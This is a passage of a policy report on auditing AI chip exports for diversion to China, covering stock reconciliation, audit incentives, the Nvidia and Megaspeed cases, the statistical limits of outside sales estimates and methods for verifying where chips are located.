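The auditor can also work out how many chips must have left without looking at the sales records:

*opening stock + chips received + returns − closing stock − scrap = shipments*

Tarnwick began the year with 120,000 chips in stock. It received 1,000,000 from the packaging plant and 10,000 back from customers, scrapped 5,000 and ended the year with 90,000.

*120,000 + 1,000,000 + 10,000 − 90,000 − 5,000 = 1,035,000*

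Tarnwick reported shipping 1,000,000 chips, 35,000 fewer than left its stock. An ordinary miscount is too small to explain the gap, since even a 2 percent error in the closing stock would be only 1,800 chips. Most innocent explanations have a guilty counterpart that would produce the same totals.

| Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Record that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick sent out warranty replacements, which it doesn't count | Staff disguised sales as replacements | Serial numbers of the failed chips, and proof that they came back |
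| More chips were in transit at the end of the year than at the start, and Tarnwick counts on arrival | The chips went to a buyer that Tarnwick concealed | Waybills and the named customers' signed receipts |
| Distributors hold chips that Tarnwick still owns | Distributors have already sold them to buyers they don't disclose | A count of the distributors' stock, and their sales ledgers |
| Tarnwick installed chips in its own data centres | Tarnwick invented the installations to cover sales | Rack maps, and a check of the machines |
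| Staff threw away faulty chips without logging them | Staff sold working chips privately | Test results, and the recycler's receipts |
| The closing count missed a warehouse | Someone stole the chips | A recount, and the warehouse's gate logs |

Suppose the records account for 9,000 replacements, 14,000 extra chips in transit and 7,000 chips in Tarnwick's data centres. That leaves 5,000 chips unexplained, or half a percent of reported shipments. The auditor can identify these chips individually instead of writing them off. The auditor lists the serial number of every chip that was in stock or came in during the year, then removes those that Tarnwick has accounted for. The auditor can then give the remaining 5,000 numbers to server makers and warranty departments, who may know where the chips are.

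A seller can make the sum balance by falsifying another figure. If Tarnwick had claimed 40,000 scrapped chips instead of 5,000, the gap would have disappeared, so the auditor should check scrap and returns as carefully as sales. If a seller reported more chips than left its stock, that would suggest invented sales.

The auditor also can't use the sum to check where chips went. If Tarnwick moves 10,000 chips from its Irish total to its US total, its worldwide total stays the same, but its ceiling for exports to China could rise by 5,000. So the auditor also has to check delivery addresses for the January rule.

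### What the financial auditors have already checked

Accounting firms already audit listed companies' annual accounts, using some of the same methods. They match a sample of sales to delivery documents and payments, and attend stock counts. At large US companies, they also give an opinion on the controls meant to keep errors out of the accounts. Tarnwick's auditor can ask for the accounting firm's count sheets as evidence for the 90,000 chips in closing stock.

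The accountants, however, certify only that the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects, and they judge what is material mainly in money. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5 percent of pre-tax profit. If Tarnwick makes $8 billion before tax, the threshold is $400 million, the price of 20,000 chips at $20,000 each. Accounts with an error of that size could still get a clean opinion. The audited accounts usually don't include the number of chips shipped.

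Diversion may not cause an accounting error. If a reseller pays Tarnwick for 5,000 chips and smuggles them into China, Tarnwick has earned the revenue and recorded it correctly. The accountants need to know that the reseller received the goods and paid for them, and they can establish that without finding out who uses the chips. US law requires them to look for illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts, and to raise any others they come across with the company, but it doesn't require them to search for export violations in general.

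Figures for sales by country have a similar limit. An auditor could confirm that Nvidia had correctly attributed revenue to Singapore based on billing addresses without knowing where any of the chips were.

### Who should do the checking?

Avellar and Grunewald consider three possible checkers, which are the exporter's own staff, BIS and outside auditors accredited by BIS.

| Checker | Strengths | Weaknesses |
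|---|---|---|
| Seller's own staff | See all the seller's systems every day and cost least | Depend on the seller for pay and promotion |
| BIS | Can demand records, read export filings and impose penalties | Has few staff for the number of exporters |
| Accredited auditors | Can hire as the work grows and compare several sellers | Have no accreditation scheme yet, can't read export filings unless BIS lets them, and may depend on the seller for fees |

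The seller's staff could sensibly check the full list every quarter, while an outside auditor draws the samples. BIS could then recheck a few of the auditor's files and investigate anything still unexplained. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the document review, and suggest that BIS build an online platform where companies would upload their records. That would save BIS staff time, but the software would still need the other firm's copy of a record to catch a good forgery.

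Under the accreditation proposal, an exporter could volunteer for an audit, or BIS could make one a condition of exporting. BIS could also give auditors secure access to the relevant export filings. A separate IAPS report, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, describes the full scheme.

If exporters choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. The problem is worse when there are few clients, and Nvidia sells so many of the chips in question that an audit firm could depend on its fees to stay in business.

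Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing how auditors are hired and paid can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

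BIS could copy most of this by charging exporters a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Rechecking a chip audit would be harder than measuring a chimney again, because a second auditor who reads the same forged invoice will reach the same wrong answer. The second auditor should therefore check with the carrier, the packaging plant or the customer.

### Cost and confidentiality

An audit of this size could cost little compared with the chips. If each trace takes six hours at $300 an hour, 300 traces cost $540,000, about the price of 20 H200s in China. A one-dollar fee on each of Tarnwick's million chips would raise nearly twice that amount. Small resellers would find the cost harder to bear, especially if several auditors asked them for the same documents.

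The chip industry has already objected to related paperwork. A January 2025 BIS rule made foundries and packaging companies presume that certain advanced chips needed a licence unless an approved party attested otherwise. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the rule imposed a "substantial regulatory burden" on every batch of prototypes, though a batch usually held only a few hundred dies per design. It also objected that a packaging company might have to attest to a finished chip before receiving the parts, and so could vouch only for the planned design.

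Both complaints were about attestations, but they also apply to audits. An auditor could skip prototype batches below a set size, as long as someone added up the batches to check that the seller wasn't splitting a large order. An auditor should also ask each company only about what it could observe at the time. For example, a packaging plant can confirm how many chips it dispatched, but not which data centre they reached.

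Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, since a trace exposes the business of companies that never hired the auditor. The documents for one server can reveal what its maker paid for chips and who a reseller's customers are. The reseller may fear that Tarnwick will use this information to sell directly to those customers. The US government keeps export filings from the public partly for commercial reasons. An auditor could protect these companies by giving Tarnwick only the result of each trace and sending the documents for any failed trace to BIS. BIS would also need to stop audit firms that work for both Nvidia and AMD from passing information between the two chip companies.

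### What the testing laboratories check

The independent laboratories in the January 2026 rule already act as private checkers, but their task is narrow. The laboratory chooses a sample of chips, for which the rule sets no size, and confirms that their TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the application states (Federal Register, 2026).

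The laboratory doesn't have to check the shipment's quantity or destination. Suppose Tarnwick has a licence for 8,000 chips and the laboratory tests 80 of them. If all 80 match the application, the laboratory can issue its certificate even if the shipment holds 9,000 chips or is going to someone other than the licensed buyer.

BIS could close part of this gap with little extra work by having the laboratory record the number of chips and their serial numbers, since every shipment already has to go through its review. That would give BIS an independent count of exports to China, but not of US shipments.

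The rule also limits the laboratory's conflicts of interest. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, can't own a stake in any party to the sale and can't gain from the export except through its testing fees. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose access to the more lenient licensing policy until they name a replacement, so they have a reason to avoid laboratories with a poor reputation. But the exporter still chooses the laboratory and presumably pays the fees, so a laboratory that wants repeat business has some reason to please the exporter.

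### Nvidia's compliance officers

Nvidia gave two different reporting lines for its new chief compliance officer within a week. On 23 November 2026, when it announced Huang's return as chief executive, it said the officer would report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. On 30 November it said the officer would report to both Huang and the board. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the chief security officer and a new vice president of global intelligence and national security will report directly to Huang.

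The vice president's team will assess the security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software so they can verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the compliance post was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". There is a case for having the officer report to the chief executive, who can stop a sale within the hour, while a board committee may not meet for weeks. The arrangement is most likely to fail when the chief executive wants the sale. The officer's independence then depends on who can dismiss them, who sets their pay and whether they can meet directors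 without Huang. The board's new export control committee could hold those powers.

Testimony to Congress in December raised doubts about who had previously been in charge of compliance. Huang told House members on 1 December that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). After Teter's interview the next day, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, summarised Teter's answer as "it really wasn't him", according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Both interviews were behind closed doors, and these accounts come from lawmakers, some through summaries that the committee's Republican majority chose to publish.

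According to the majority, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. A chief executive needn't remember such figures, but Huang had said in October that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. An auditor would therefore want to see the worksheet from that count, with its dates, sites and serial numbers.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Whether 50 is a lot depends on how many chips Nvidia looked for. Fifty missing from a sample of 300 would be alarming, while 50 missing from a full count of 100,000 could be a record-keeping error. Before it counts, a company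 should decide how many missing chips it will treat as a warning sign, and it should keep looking for missing chips even when there are fewer.

The witnesses also gave different dates for Nvidia's ban on sales to Megaspeed. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang told the committee on 3 December that Teter had put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025. According to the House summary, Teter ordered the block in October 2025. They may have meant separate steps. The list's edit history should show when each company was added, and an auditor could then search for later shipments to Megaspeed or its subsidiary Speedmatrix, which Nvidia also blocked. Huang said the ban followed blocked inspections of some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026),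 so records of the attempted inspections would also help date it.

In 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, but he later told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof that Megaspeed had. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argues that no company can stop smuggling alone. He told the senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", a buyer who may not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

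Teter said that Nvidia had since November blocked sales to companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive, but indicated that it might not have told the server makers that supply customers in Southeast Asia. A server maker that doesn't know about a block can keep selling to a blocked company, and Nvidia's own shipment records won't show a problem. An auditor should ask each server maker when it received the no-sale list, and compare the names on the list with that server maker's sales.

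## Comparing the seller's figures with those of suppliers, customs and customers

An auditor with access to the books of Tarnwick, the invented seller, could add up its stock and find that 35,000 more chips had left than it reported shipping. Someone without that access has to look for the gap in figures from the suppliers of Tarnwick's wafers, packaging and memory, from the carriers and customs offices that handle its chips, and from the customers that buy and power them.

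| Source | What it measures | Who can see it | Usual error | Does its holder depend on the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry wafers | Silicon made for each designer | Foundry and designer; the public sees revenue by manufacturing process | Unknown prices and numbers of good dies | Yes, if the seller is a large customer |
| Advanced packaging | Packages made, or capacity to make them | Packaging plant and designer; analysts publish capacity estimates | Idle capacity, or capacity used by other designers | Yes, if the seller is a large customer |
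| High-bandwidth memory | Memory bought for the chips | Memory maker and buyer; the public sees some revenue totals | Stockpiled memory, changing prices | Partly, since it has other customers |
| Customs entries | Value, and sometimes number, of goods crossing a border | Governments; data firms sell some countries' records | Broad product codes, goods that cross two borders | No, but a trader fills in the entry |
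| Server makers' sales | Revenue from finished servers | Server maker; investors see totals | Other parts included in the price | Yes, since it needs the seller's chips |
| Buyers' capital spending | Money spent on equipment and buildings | Anyone, if the buyer is a listed company | Unknown share spent on chips | Rarely, though some neoclouds do |
| Data-centre power | Electricity a site can draw, or does draw | Utility and operator; some companies publish capacity | Unused capacity, other equipment | No |

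### From wafers to chips

A million Tarnwick chips would need 20,000 wafers if each wafer yielded 50 good dies. Suppose an outsider knew the exact number of wafers, but only that each yielded between 45 and 55 good dies. The estimate could then be anywhere from 900,000 to 1.1 million chips.

Outsiders rarely know the number of wafers either. TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components calculates the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. The result for 2025 is about 2.2 million wafers in TSMC's 5-nanometre family. Tarnwick's 20,000 wafers would be less than 1 percent of that, too few to detect in the total. For the newer 3-nanometre process, Epoch AI's quarterly totals were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm.

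Packaging figures are rougher because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity. Analysts estimate it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI interpolates linearly between such year-end figures to get monthly ones. High-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the die and feeds it data, comes from a few manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates the size of the whole market by dividing one manufacturer's memory revenue by that manufacturer's estimated market share. It trusts the annual totals more than the quarterly ones.

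Suppliers also record their work on a chip weeks before the seller records the sale. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes a die about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. If Tarnwick's output grows by 10 percent a quarter, the foundry will finish about 8 percent more dies in any quarter than Tarnwick ships. A checker who compares the two companies' figures for the same quarter will see a surplus that looks like unreported shipments, even if Tarnwick has reported every chip.

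### Borders, budgets and electricity

Customs records can show where chips went, but most trade statistics use categories too broad to identify AI chips. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* says international product codes can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors and PCs. For example, Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The surge is a good reason to ask questions, but the total doesn't show how many of the GPUs were AI accelerators or whether they stayed in Malaysia.

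Customs data can still help estimate national shares. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* used them to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If China is left out, as in CNAS's estimate of the H200 export ceiling, the US share is 80 percent. Using that share would lower CNAS's ceiling from 890,000 H200s to about 840,000, assuming they are spread around the world like other AI chips.

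Server makers' revenue includes much more than the accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data cites an estimate that an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38 percent more than its eight chips. Dividing the server's price by the price of one chip would therefore give a count of about 11 chips instead of eight.

Capital spending has the same problem on a larger scale, because it also pays for land, buildings and power equipment. If a customer spends $10 billion, with 40 to 60 percent going on Tarnwick chips at $20,000 each, it has bought between 200,000 and 300,000 chips. But accountants audit the buyer's total, and most large buyers have no reason to adjust it to suit a chip seller.

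A data centre's power capacity gives a check on how many chips a customer has installed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 50,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each. Power capacity doesn't show who made the chips, and a new site may have its grid connection long before its servers arrive.

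### How Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing, which was $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025. It splits each quarter's revenue between chip models using what Nvidia's executives told investors, such as a remark that Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of data-centre computing revenue in one quarter. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price taken from press reports and analysts.

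An estimate of chip sales based on revenue depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI put Hopper revenue outside China at about $126 billion, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or about 5 million at $25,000.

Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method when he said how many chips Nvidia had shipped outside China through October 2025.

| Generation | Huang's figure | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
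|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell, in packages | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The figures for total sales match much more closely than those for Hopper or Blackwell alone. This fits one of Epoch AI's explanations, that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. A good match on total sales is therefore weak evidence about any one model, which matters because BIS sets export limits by model.

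For most chips and quarters, Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, whose chip numbers it had to estimate with little direct evidence. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had shipped, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*.

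Google buys its TPU accelerators through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue and the likely price of each chip to estimate how many are shipped. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65 percent more than in the second. Timing errors are larger when shipments grow this fast, because counting a few weeks' shipments in the wrong quarter can change that quarter's total by tens of thousands of chips.

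### The smallest gap that outsiders could detect

Suppose three outsiders estimate Tarnwick's shipments, one from wafers, one from prices and revenue, and one from customers' spending. Each estimate has a standard error of 15 percent, which means that about two-thirds of such estimates would fall within 15 percent of the truth. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the three has a standard error of

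*15% ÷ √3 ≈ 8.7%*

By the usual 95 percent standard, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 17 percent. For a seller of Tarnwick's size, that is more than 170,000 chips. The 35,000 chips missing from Tarnwick's report are only 3.4 percent of the 1,035,000 that left its stock. Even if Tarnwick had reported every chip, the average of the estimates would differ from its figure by at least 3.4 percent about 70 percent of the time. A checker would need about 75 independent estimates of this quality for a 3.4 percent gap to be significant.

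A real gap of exactly 17 percent would also go undetected half the time, because errors in the estimates are as likely to make it look smaller as larger. The gap would have to be about 24 percent to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

The assumed error of 15 percent is, if anything, too low for outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts Nvidia's A100 sales in early 2022 at about 148,000, with a 90 percent range from 113,000 to 191,000. That range implies a standard error of about 16 percent, even though the A100 is an old chip from the company that Epoch AI knows best. In its more typical range, the top is twice the bottom, which implies a standard error of about 21 percent. With three estimates that uncertain, only a gap above 24 percent would stand out.

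### When the estimates share a source

Dividing by √3 is correct only if the three outsiders' errors are independent. If all three take the price of a Tarnwick chip from the same analyst and that price is too high, they will all count too few chips. The table shows how the limit changes with the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the estimates have no errors in common and 1 when their errors are identical.

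| Correlation | Standard error of the average | Smallest gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 24% |
| 1 | 15% | 29% |

Averaging the outsiders' estimates can't remove the error they share, so with a correlation of 0.5, the limit stays above 20 percent no matter how many outsiders take part.

Estimates of real chip sales rely heavily on the same sources. CNAS and IFP both began with Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hoppers, so their agreement on that number doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* builds on the same sales data. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also drew on Epoch AI to chart the growth of AI computing clusters. Epoch AI's figures for the wafers and memory used by Nvidia aren't a separate check on Nvidia's chip sales either, because Epoch AI calculates them from those sales and from the inventory in Nvidia's accounts.

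Some of the shared information comes from the seller. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a software bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The correction raised its count of Hoppers above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. This was a sensible way to get the best estimate, because Nvidia knows what it sold, but it means Epoch AI's total can no longer be used to check Nvidia's disclosure independently.

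Relying on reported revenue is a more serious weakness, because the estimate can expose a false chip count only if the revenue figure is true. If Tarnwick sold 35,000 chips secretly and left the income out of its accounts, an estimate based on its revenue would miss those chips too.

### What foundries report to BIS

A government can demand figures that outsiders have to estimate. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had counts from Tarnwick's foundry and packaging plant with an error of 1 percent, it could easily see a gap of 3.4 percent. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries to file quarterly reports that look suited to this purpose, under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

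Each report includes a know-your-customer form and the chip designer's name, address and contact person. It also lists the controlled chips that the foundry sold for that designer during the quarter, by product name, model number if known, and quantity. Reporting quarters end in January, April, July and October, and BIS must receive each report by the end of the following month.

BIS could use these reports to check Tarnwick's figures if they covered Tarnwick. Four reports ending on 31 July would match Tarnwick's year to 30 September quite well, because about ten weeks pass between making a die and selling the chip. Tarnwick recorded a million chips from its packaging plant. If each chip has one die and the plant ruins 5 percent of the dies, the foundry should have reported about 1,053,000 dies. If it reported 1.2 million, about 140,000 chips would be unaccounted for. BIS would still need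 Tarnwick's stock figures to work out how many of the chips made were shipped.

But the reports cover only designers that BIS calls "authorized". These are companies from Taiwan and certain other countries that have agreed to give the foundry the required information. The reports don't cover "approved" designers, which BIS has already vetted. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon. The reports therefore can't be used to check the counts that matter most for exports to China.

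BIS designed the reports to catch unfamiliar companies that lie to a foundry about how powerful their chips are. The know-your-customer form includes questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Once a designer is approved, BIS stops getting the foundry's figures, though it can impose reporting on an approved designer that causes concern. Since April 2026, designers have had to apply for approval to remain authorized, and they lose authorized status 180 days after applying. Extending the reports to approved designers would give BIS a production count that did not come from the seller, and foundries already collect the same figures for other customers.

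The November 2026 rule tightened the controls on foundries and packaging companies without doing this. According to National Law Review, it restricts their ability to vouch that an advanced chip is too weak to need a licence. This applies if the chip's designer is located in, or has a parent company from, China, certain other restricted countries, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer must now generally be approved or authorized. Foundries also need a licence to send an advanced AI chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

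The rule's new monthly reports may be more useful for counting. Exports to those last five countries need a licence unless the user is a US-headquartered company and someone reports the sale to BIS by the first business day of the next month. Each report lists the parties, their parent companies, the destination, quantity, date, TPP and exact product code. BIS could add these reports to its licence records and compare the total for, say, Malaysia with Malaysian import data. The seller's side would still supply the report, but an omitted shipment might show up in the import data.

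### Megaspeed's imports

Estimates of total sales can't reveal a single buyer's missing chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, accounted for nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton about a New York Times investigation. If all those chips had gone to China, the worldwide total would have been the same. Comparing records for Megaspeed alone gave a much clearer result.

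New York Times reporters reviewed shipment records and visited sites in four countries for *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. They found a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. According to the senator's letter, US officials had also found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia told the newspaper there was no evidence that anyone had smuggled its chips into China.

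Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* reports that Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia had seen at Megaspeed's data centres and found a difference of tens of thousands of chips. According to a version of the story carried by MEXC, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed imports of 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, from Megaspeed's launch in 2023 through November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand of them on their visits.

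The customs figures are plausible, since they work out at about $34,000 per GPU, which fits a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell hardware at the prices Epoch AI uses. Double counting could explain some of the gap, because a server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records. The entries might also have counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately. But if half of the 136,000 were Blackwells, correcting for this would still leave 34,000 of them, far more than a few thousand.

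Nvidia said the rest were in storage. An official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing. Knowing the number in storage would have largely settled the question. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, which is a long time to leave such expensive equipment in a warehouse, though a delayed data centre could explain it.

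Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, rents data-centre space in Malaysia. It can import AI chips without a permit, but since July 2025 it has needed one to send American AI chips out again. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, Malaysia's trade ministry never gave it a permit and is now working with customs to find out whether any of its chips left the country. Import records alone can't show this, because chips smuggled out would have no export entry.

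The United States blacklisted Megaspeed in late November 2026 over the risk that its chips would reach unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has publicly accounted for all 136,000 GPUs.

### Gigabyte's Malaysian customer

The Blackwell rack in Shanghai was a much smaller discrepancy, and Bloomberg found it through loan papers rather than by comparing totals. The rack held 72 accelerators and could weigh more than 1,500 kg, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

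When Bloomberg asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack, the company refused to answer, citing its policy. Three days after the story appeared, Gigabyte said it had sold the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but would not name the customer. It said that the rack should never have reached Shanghai and that it couldn't explain how it got there, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

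Gigabyte's sales records were apparently accurate. They listed a sale to a Malaysian company, and no one has shown that the sale didn't take place. Gigabyte had also obtained written promises from its customers not to divert servers. It believed it had later sent the Malaysian company more small shipments. Those shipments are the obvious ones to trace next, but on 30 November Gigabyte said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

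The case doesn't connect the rack to Megaspeed, and import records that Reuters reviewed don't settle whether the two are linked. The records show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary bought Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit between 2024 and 2026. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. The buyer it described was in Malaysia, where Megaspeed also had subsidiaries.

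Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. If all of it were racks like those Apple reportedly bought for $3.7 million to $4 million each, that would be about 70 racks, or 5,000 accelerators. That is less than 0.2 percent of the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

Searches of trade records also find small amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says this is almost certainly an undercount, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned by name. Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggling into China mainly on indictments and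 journalism, not on a gap between chips made and chips found (*Chip smuggling*).

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Each figure would help check the other, and both could be compared with outside records, imports with customs entries and power use with the electricity company's meter readings.

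Suppose a data centre declares that it has imported 10,000 accelerators rated at one kilowatt each. At full power, the accelerators and the site's other equipment should together draw about 20 megawatts. If the meter shows 8 megawatts, that is enough for only 4,000 accelerators. The other 6,000 could be idle, in boxes or in another country, and an inspector would know to ask for them. An operator that had diverted chips could keep the reading up by running older hardware, but would have to pay for the electricity every month.

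The plan's value will depend on how much detail Malaysia requires. If the Shanghai rack ever entered the country, officials could identify the company that imported it from a register of serial numbers, but not from a total for each data centre.

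## Checking that the chips exist and are where the records say

Suppose Tarnwick's records place 10,000 accelerators in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and every document is genuine. The chips may still have left, as Gigabyte's rack apparently left its Malaysian buyer before turning up in Shanghai. To find out, a checker has to look at the chips, have some of them sent in for inspection, or get a signal from them.

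### Five ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare five methods in their paper, which IAPS first published in August 2026. They rate a method's effectiveness as high if state-backed buyers, smuggling brokers and companies that hide behind shell firms would all find it difficult to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated evader could get around the method. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods.

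| Method | Main costs | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Travel and inspectors' time | Invasive | High | The machines were there that day and, if inspectors switched them on, they worked |
| Fixed cameras | Buying, installing and securing the cameras | Relatively invasive, during set-up only | Medium | Nobody moved the machines in view while the cameras ran |
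| Directed video walkthrough | Staff time at both ends | Relatively invasive | Medium | Machines with the right labels were in front of the camera during the call |
| Short-notice return request | Shipping, spare chips, trained staff at embassies | Relatively invasive | High | The owner could produce that chip within a day or two |
| Signal delay | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Not invasive | High | A chip with the right key was within a certain distance when it replied |

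Return requests and signal delay both get high ratings, but nobody uses either to enforce export controls yet, so there is no evidence of how smugglers would respond. Inspections have already been used for this, and someone allegedly tried to pass one with replicas.

Before an inspection, the company would send its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who would guide the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors would check the guides' credentials, pick machines at random, check their serial numbers against the inventory and make sure they work. An inspector without an inventory can still notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds. Avellar and Grunewald would save inspections for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found a problem, which seems sensible because BIS has only 25 enforcement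 officials overseas.

Checking by video avoids the travel that site visits require. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with fixed cameras housed in containers that reveal tampering. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and giving each a secret key to prove that footage came from that camera. The agency's cameras aren't on sale, and Avellar and Grunewald couldn't confirm that the best commercial model they found records its location and the time.

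In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and an auditor decides where it goes. The auditor might have the employee open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Such requests make it harder to pass off a recording as live, though real-time deepfakes remain a threat. Live video also shows what is in a room better than it shows where the room is. A server hall in Shanghai can look much like one in Johor, so the auditor should ask to see the outside of the building too.

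### Asking for a chip back

With a return request, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office would need secure storage and people who can recognise a fake chip.

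BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, including chips that have changed hands abroad. It would also have to consider how quickly a smuggled chip could travel, since a direct flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than six hours. A smuggler with a cooperative buyer could retrieve one chip within 48 hours, though retrieving dozens at once would be much harder. Avellar and Grunewald would make owners use an established courier, whose records should show where it collected the parcel.

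Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add little to data centres' existing work. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and 59 return requests would add 13 percent. But the Johor data centre would replace only about 45 a year, so 59 requests there would more than double the work. Return requests therefore add little work when used to estimate how many chips are missing from a country, but a lot when used to clear a single site.

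### How many chips to check

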